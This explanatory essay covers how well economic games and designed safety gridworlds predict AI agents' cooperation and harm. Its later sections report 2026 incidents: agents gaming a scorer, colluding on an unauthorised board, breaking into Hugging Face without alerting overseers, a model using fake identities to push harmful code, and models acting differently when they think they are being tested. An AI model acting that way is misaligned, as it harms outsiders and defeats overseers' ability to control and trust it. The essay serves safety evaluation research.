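| Common pool with punishment: extraction | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: gift to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

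The 95% intervals the researchers calculated all exclude zero except the one for common-pool extraction and completeness. They conclude that cooperative disposition is "a distinct, measurable property" of language models that general ability does not explain.

### What the coefficients measure

Heavy withdrawal in the O-Ring game was associated with reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. The other games don't support a simple rule that cooperative models make better teams. In four of them, it is clear which behavior is cooperative: more effort in Weakest-Link, less extraction from either common pool, and larger gifts to the group. Across these four games and the three report outcomes, only four of the twelve coefficients have the sign that the rule predicts. For example, models that made more effort in Weakest-Link wrote more accurate reports, but the reports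 were less complete and of lower quality.

The two common-pool games also produced suspiciously large coefficients for quality. A model two standard deviations more extractive than another in one game, and otherwise identical, would score 1.3 points higher on a 1-point scale. Coefficients this large usually appear when two predictors are nearly the same. Both games measure extraction from the same pool, so few models will be high on one and low on the other, and the equation can assign a large positive effect to one and a large negative effect to the other. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only 0.13 points. Kumar and colleagues similarly attribute a puzzling negative coefficient for one of their benchmarks to its overlap with other predictors.

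Some game scores may reflect a tendency to answer with large numbers. Several small models extracted 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, which looks greedy, and chose efforts of 9.9 or 10 in Weakest-Link, which looks cooperative. They also contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where about 1 was enough. Kumar and colleagues say these models do not distinguish between the games. The printed instructions may have contributed to the problem, since some mention eight players, or eight members of a group, in a game with two groups of five.

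This habit may also explain the O-Ring result. A model that always answers 10 withdraws too much, while a model that works out the answer 6 has shown that it can follow unusual rules. Kumar and colleagues interpret low withdrawal as conserving a shared resource. Elsewhere they describe the weaker models as withdrawing from joint work, but in this game a player who withdraws nothing contributes nothing. A linear coefficient cannot separate these readings because it treats a fall from 10 to 6 and a fall from 6 to 2 as equally good.

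If O-Ring measured restraint with shared resources, we would expect it to matter most when the team's budget was tight, but the budget was rarely tight. At the prices the researchers charged, a run with the median numbers of input and output tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) cost about 15 cents. For 39 of the 41 models, the average run cost less than the smallest budget, 50 cents. Budget size had no detectable effect on any of the three scores. The agents on a team also had no private payoffs, so the task rewarded competence and coordination but offered little temptation to defect.

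### Whether the association would hold for new models

Each model has one score per game, which the analysis repeats for every condition in which that model wrote reports. This is the situation of the invented laboratory with forty agents and 85 conditions, and almost the same numbers. The equation for a report by model i in condition k is

score = α + β·(game measures of i) + γ·(features of k) + δ·(benchmarks and size of i) + error

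The analysis has no separate term for each model, so it treats all of a model's reports as independent evidence. Kumar and colleagues did include terms for model and family in their analysis of the games alone.

As a rough correction, if a share ρ of the unexplained variation is common to all of a model's conditions, the margins of error should be wider by a factor of about √(1 + 84ρ). If ρ is 0.1, they would be three times as wide, and the link between Weakest-Link effort and accuracy would no longer differ clearly from zero. If ρ is 0.3, they would be five times as wide, and the link between O-Ring and accuracy would no longer differ clearly from zero either, though O-Ring's links with quality and completeness still would. The real margins are probably somewhat wider still, because the number of conditions per model ranged from 6 to 179, and several of the 41 models are the same network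 with reasoning switched on or off.

The equation uses eleven characteristics of each model: six game measures, three benchmarks, size, and whether it is a reasoning variant. Eleven irrelevant characteristics would account for about 27% of the variation among 41 models by chance. Testing the equation on models left out of the fit would be more informative than this calculation, but Kumar and colleagues report no such test, either for single models or for whole families.

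Their main method lets the report scores influence the estimates of game behaviour, which could inflate the relation between the two, so they also estimated game behaviour first and then held it fixed. The O-Ring coefficients barely changed, but the share of variation in quality that the equation explained fell from 53% to 41%, and the negative link between Weakest-Link effort and completeness became indistinguishable from zero. Rewording the prompt made no clear difference to play in the games.

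The grading was less reliable for accuracy than for the other outcomes. A second language model's grades correlated with the first's at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. When two experts graded 50 reports, the main grader differed from them by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If the researchers rescaled those grades evenly to run from 0 to 1, O-Ring's coefficient for accuracy equals about a tenth of a point on the original scale. Its coefficient for completeness equals almost a whole point, which would be useful to a developer if it held for new models.

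Kumar and colleagues call their result a "predictive association" rather than a causal effect, and note that more capable models might do better in both the games and the task. They use the benchmark scores to reduce this problem, but the scores can account only for the differences in ability that they measure.

### The same instruction in both settings

One part of the study avoids most of these difficulties because the researchers varied the prompts given to each model instead of comparing different models. They sometimes prompted agents to consider what the others were thinking, an ability known as theory of mind. In the games, this moved play closer to the best outcome for the group by 0.035, on a scale where 1 is the distance between selfish play and that outcome. No other prompting strategy had a clear effect.

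In the team task, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. It also didn't noticeably change how often teams passed work to one another. The direction of the effect therefore carried over to one of the three outcomes, and the effect was small in both settings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models can reason about other minds in a simple game but struggle to use that reasoning while they analyse data and write. Better cooperation also may not have improved the reports much, since the agents already shared a goal.

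The researchers counted 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms in the teams' discussions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant relation between any of the themes they examined and how a model had played the games. Word counts can miss a lot, but this result doesn't support the idea that one cooperative disposition governs both the games and the teamwork.

### The case for cheap screening

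A developer may not care why a game predicts good teamwork, as long as it does so quickly. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run of the scientific task. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 20 repetitions give a reliable profile. Twenty repetitions take around half an hour, about as long as three runs of the task.

A developer with only one task in mind may well learn more from three runs of that task than from any number of games. The games save effort if the same profile predicts performance across many tasks. This remains to be tested, because the study covered four scientific datasets but only one way of organising the work.

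The games also have to improve on predictions made from more readily available information. IFEval, a standard benchmark of instruction following, was positively related to all three outcomes, and developers often publish the score. A useful test would compare two forecasts for models outside the sample, one based on benchmarks alone and the other on benchmarks and games together. It should also include the most capable models. Kumar and colleagues left these out, partly so that no model would grade its own output, and the shift from GPT-4o to its successors in *CoopEval* suggests that behaviour in games can change a good deal from one generation to the next.

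## Designed examples of harm and the harm that appeared

The economic games and team tasks tested whether language models would work with others. Researchers also design situations in which an agent can do damage and observe whether it does. These situations pose the same forecasting problem, but they can be compared with incidents in 2026 in which AI agents harmed or tried to harm outsiders in ways nobody had planned.

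### Two ways to score harm

The side-effects grid from the 2017 suite has a hidden penalty for pushing a box into a corner and a smaller hidden penalty of 5 points for leaving it against a wall. In either place, the agent can no longer return the box to where it started. Harm here means losing an option, even one that nobody values. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither took this loss into account. In a tomato-watering grid, both learned to alter their own observations instead of watering the plants.

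The hidden score also counts progress towards the goal, which makes it an awkward measure of harm. An agent that stood still for all 100 steps would damage nothing and score −100, while the careless agent scores 35.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) measured harm by what another agent loses. In its craft-world, two agents each have to make a wooden box and leave. Both need a key to enter the factory, and there is only one. An agent that leaves with the key saves a step but ruins the other agent's task, and its own reward doesn't reflect the harm.

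The researchers then made the harm count in the agent's reward by adding the second agent's reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α. The table shows the results when both agents were in the grid at once. The second agent followed a handwritten policy.

| Caring coefficient | What the trained agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
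| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the trained agent loses 1 point and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. By waiting, it loses 8 points and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when α exceeds 1.

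An agent that cares more about one neighbour can do more harm to others. In a second illustration, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the agent's coefficient for that neighbour is 1, its best policy is to walk round the garden. If the coefficient is 10, its best policy is to spend 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way.

When agents act one after another, the first agent cannot observe the rewards of those who come later. It gets an estimate instead:

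added reward = γα Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the first agent finishes, V is a value function that a later agent might have, and P(V) is the probability that it has it. Because the first agent is penalized for its harm only when it finishes, it may do better never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this loophole disappears if every step carries a penalty, the agent does not discount future rewards, and it has some way to finish. They leave open how an agent would get realistic estimates of what other people value.

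In both papers, agents predictably caused the harm that their rewards did not account for. The more informative question is whether a remedy that works in such a grid also works in a larger world.

### A penalty for changing what is possible

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a remedy that doesn't require anyone to list the possible harms. The agent pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other aims. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in small grids, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula as follows, in slightly different notation:

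R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step. Each of the N auxiliary aims has its own reward, and Qᵢ is the value of an action for an agent pursuing aim i. λ sets how severe the penalty is.

Suppose there is one auxiliary aim, which earns 1 point when the box reaches a marked cell, and the discount factor is 0.9. The distances in this example are invented.

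| Action | Steps until the box could reach the cell | Value for the auxiliary aim | Penalty if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Push the box sideways | 7 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Push the box into a corner | Never | 0 | 0.59 |

The marked cell doesn't matter to the agent or the designer. The penalty works because a box stuck in a corner is useless for many aims, so the loss can be measured with almost any of them. In the 2017 grid, the careful route scores 2 points less than the other route, and their penalties differ by 0.48. If we ignore small penalties on later steps, λ would have to be above about 4.2 for the agent to take the careful route.

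The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because it uses the absolute difference. It also measures only the agent's own abilities. An agent that keeps the key in craft-world can still enter the factory itself, so the penalty may not reflect the other agent's loss. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues contrast their method with AUP on this point.

### From dozens of states to billions

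In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built the larger world, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so one disturbance can spread far. Their first agents did the tasks well but caused large side effects.

Turner and colleagues list how SafeLife differs from the 2017 grids. Those grids had dozens of states, a handful of fixed maps and one possible side effect, which happened immediately. SafeLife has billions of states, random maps, many possible side effects, and damage that unfolds over time.

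The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward. A hidden score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been if the agent had never acted, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4 points.

The researchers needed an auxiliary aim that an agent could learn in such a large world. They had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each screen into a single number. That number, which has no obvious meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to value actions by this reward, then normally 3.9 million more learning the actual task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, without a penalty.

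| Task | What earns reward | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Creating grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| append-spawn | The same, while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| append-still | The same, among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

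The small grids therefore correctly predicted that the penalty would reduce side effects, which it did in all four tasks, but they didn't predict by how much. The weakest result was in prune-still-easy, where a cruder penalty did much better. The cruder penalty applied to every cell that differed from the start of the episode. This suits a level where only the agent changes cells, but it reduced the agent's reward. In append-spawn, where cells also change by themselves, the agent trained with it wandered and usually earned nothing.

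The 28% figure probably makes the penalty look more effective than it is. It comes from the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings, and in another set of runs on that task with the same settings, just over half of the side effects remained. The researchers also tested agents on the same eight levels used for training. In separate runs with more levels, side effects tended to rise, though penalised agents still did less damage than unpenalised ones.

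Testing agents only on familiar levels can miss failures. In one of the 2017 grids, an agent crosses a lake of lava by a bridge. When Leike and colleagues moved the bridge by one cell after training, Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

The effect of adding auxiliary aims also reversed between the small grids and SafeLife. In the grids, more aims meant fewer side effects, and one grid needed about five. In SafeLife, a single aim worked well and more than two worked badly. Turner and colleagues had not expected this and leave it unexplained. A designer who copied the number of aims from the grids, as well as the general method, would have built a worse agent.

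### An agent that can tell when it is watched

Designed tests of harm can also mislead if the agent can tell when it is being tested, as one of the 2017 grids illustrates. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. A yellow tile lies on the shortest path, and the agent loses points for stepping on it only if the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

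Some arithmetic shows how much this can distort a forecast. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests as tests. It misbehaves at rate t when it believes it is being tested and at rate h when it believes the situation is real. The test then measures

m = r·t + (1 − r)·h

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, t is zero and the true rate is h = m/(1 − r). Suppose the measured rate m is 1%. The true rate is then 1.4% if r = 0.29, which is close to the measured rate, but 20% if r = 0.95.

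The first value of r is based on a figure from the website Failure First. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, recognised that it was being evaluated about 29% of the time without writing so in its reasoning. The figure is second-hand, as the website attributes it to Anthropic's own report on the model. It also leaves out cases where the model did write that it was in a test, so the total rate of recognition may be higher.

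Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. If it takes the people in a scenario for fictional characters, it might do things to them that it wouldn't do to real ones, so t is larger than h and the test exaggerates the danger. This is the usual objection to staged scenarios, and making them more realistic only partly answers it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, for example, recasts five of the 2017 grids as ordinary work, such as a database migration and a compliance review, but a model could still suspect that the database is fake. The events of July 2026 were informative because the agents involved made the opposite mistake, or at least wrote as if they had.

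### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

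*How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) describes agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 50 agents found the main board within hours of its creation. Agents shared tools and split large problems into smaller tasks. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments posted while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

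Many of the agents concluded that their assigned tasks were impossible and looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept false solutions. They broke in as part of that effort, though attacking anyone was not their initial goal. The Russian magazine Xakep, in *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), gives figures from OpenAI's report that fit this account. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the agents' discussion, about 47 times as much per task as the rest.

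The agents often recognised that hacking a real company was outside their assignment. One wrote that the task was "impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

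Some agents also gave up their own chances for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

The counts are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. The agents' written reasoning may not show what drove them, and there was far too much of it for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to a short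 period around the attack.

### Ten runs out of 122

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a smaller incident. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

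In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports Mythos 5 cases in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The other six models together had one such run in 79, so the 8% average across all seven models would describe none of them well.

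The runs were not entirely independent, however. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and it left account details that agents in later runs found and used. An evaluator who treats each run as a fresh trial would miss that the agents had turned separate trials into one shared environment. The same had happened at OpenAI on a much larger scale.

Neither incident shows how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because both involved hard hacking tasks and weakened safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how unusual such cases are. It reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. Four in 481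 million would be a misleading rate, though, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone.

### Rebuilding the incident as a test

Researchers normally design a harmful situation first and wait to see whether anything like it happens. After July they could work in the opposite order. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the AISI evaluation and put models back into them.

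The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its answers did not predict its behavior, much as the models in the collective-risk game could name the higher-payoff strategy without playing it.

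In the attacks, Mythos 5's errors about what was real always favoured continuing. An honestly confused model should make mistakes in both directions, but AISI found no case in which Mythos 5 wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, and found similar problems in other companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra.

This partly answers the objection that models misbehave in staged scenarios only because they recognise that the scenarios are staged. In July, Mythos 5 attacked even though the target was a real person. So when it reasons in a simulation that nobody real is involved, we can't conclude that it would stop if somebody were. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

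The reply is not conclusive. The replicas were simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was right, even if its stated reasons were bad. AISI studied only cybersecurity evaluations and acknowledges that models might act differently because they suspect a test. It also says that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused an action.

In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The ranking matches the original runs, where Mythos 5 was also by far the worst. But each replay started from a chosen point in the original transcript, so 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point, not the chance that a new run will end in one.

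AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training, which would mean a lower h in the formula above, and awareness of being evaluated, which would mean a higher r. Either change would produce the same lower score, but only a fall in h would make the models safer outside the test.

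### What the designers had foreseen

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Hugging Face incident "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. The designed cases partly support his view.

| What agents did in 2026 | Closest designed case | How the designed case differs |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to make a scorer accept false solutions | The tomato grid, where agents altered their own observations | Nobody else was involved |
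| Harmed outsiders while pursuing a task | The side-effects grid and craft-world | The damage was a by-product, not a means to the goal |
| Wrote that real targets were simulated | The absent-supervisor grid | The agent was always correctly informed |
| Worked together at an outsider's expense | The Melting Pot contest, where the winning agents recognised one another and removed the bots | Developers had written the rules for doing so |

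The designed examples most closely match the harm that appeared in the case of cheating. An agent that earns reward from a measurement has an incentive to tamper with it, whether the agent acts in a grid or a data centre. But we can predict from this only that tampering could happen. Nobody could have worked out from the tomato example that agents would cheat mostly on the tasks they thought impossible, or how many would join in.

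The difference in the second row matters for the remedies. Side-effect penalties are designed for agents that do damage because they are indifferent, but the agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face because they thought it would help them. AUP might still discourage this in principle, since it penalises increases in what an agent can do, and breaking into a system is such an increase. Applying it would require estimates of what an agent could achieve with every system it might reach, which is much harder than compressing a game screen into one number.

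The largest gap in the 2017 suite was cooperation towards a harmful end. Leike and colleagues left out problems involving several agents because these were harder to express as grids. Smaller incidents involving real agents gave more direct warning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR published a report in May 2026 on 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments and trying to hide what they had done. Even these cases did not indicate the scale of the July attack, which Cotra called "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (Defense One, 2026).

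Toy environments for cooperation might have been misleading here. Most of the games that measure cooperation in language models count a player as cooperative if it gives up some of its own payoff for the group. By that standard, the agents that sacrificed their own tests were highly cooperative. Suppose an agent gives up a test worth 1 point to run an experiment that raises 100 other agents' chances of success by 5 percentage points each. The group gains 5 points for the loss of 1, but this calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face. In Disempower-Grid, the reward for the assistant that blocked a bystander in a hallway also left out the harm to the bystander, although that assistant acted alone.

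A forecast also depends on whether the agents improvised their cooperation or learned it in training. Shivam reports that agents had begun leaving one another notes during training runs in May. If those notes helped the agents that read them to score, training may have strengthened the habit of writing and reading them, and similar training would probably produce it again. If the agents worked out how to cooperate from their situation in July, the same model might do so wherever it finds a shared channel and a task it can't do. The July investigation did not extend back to May. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.
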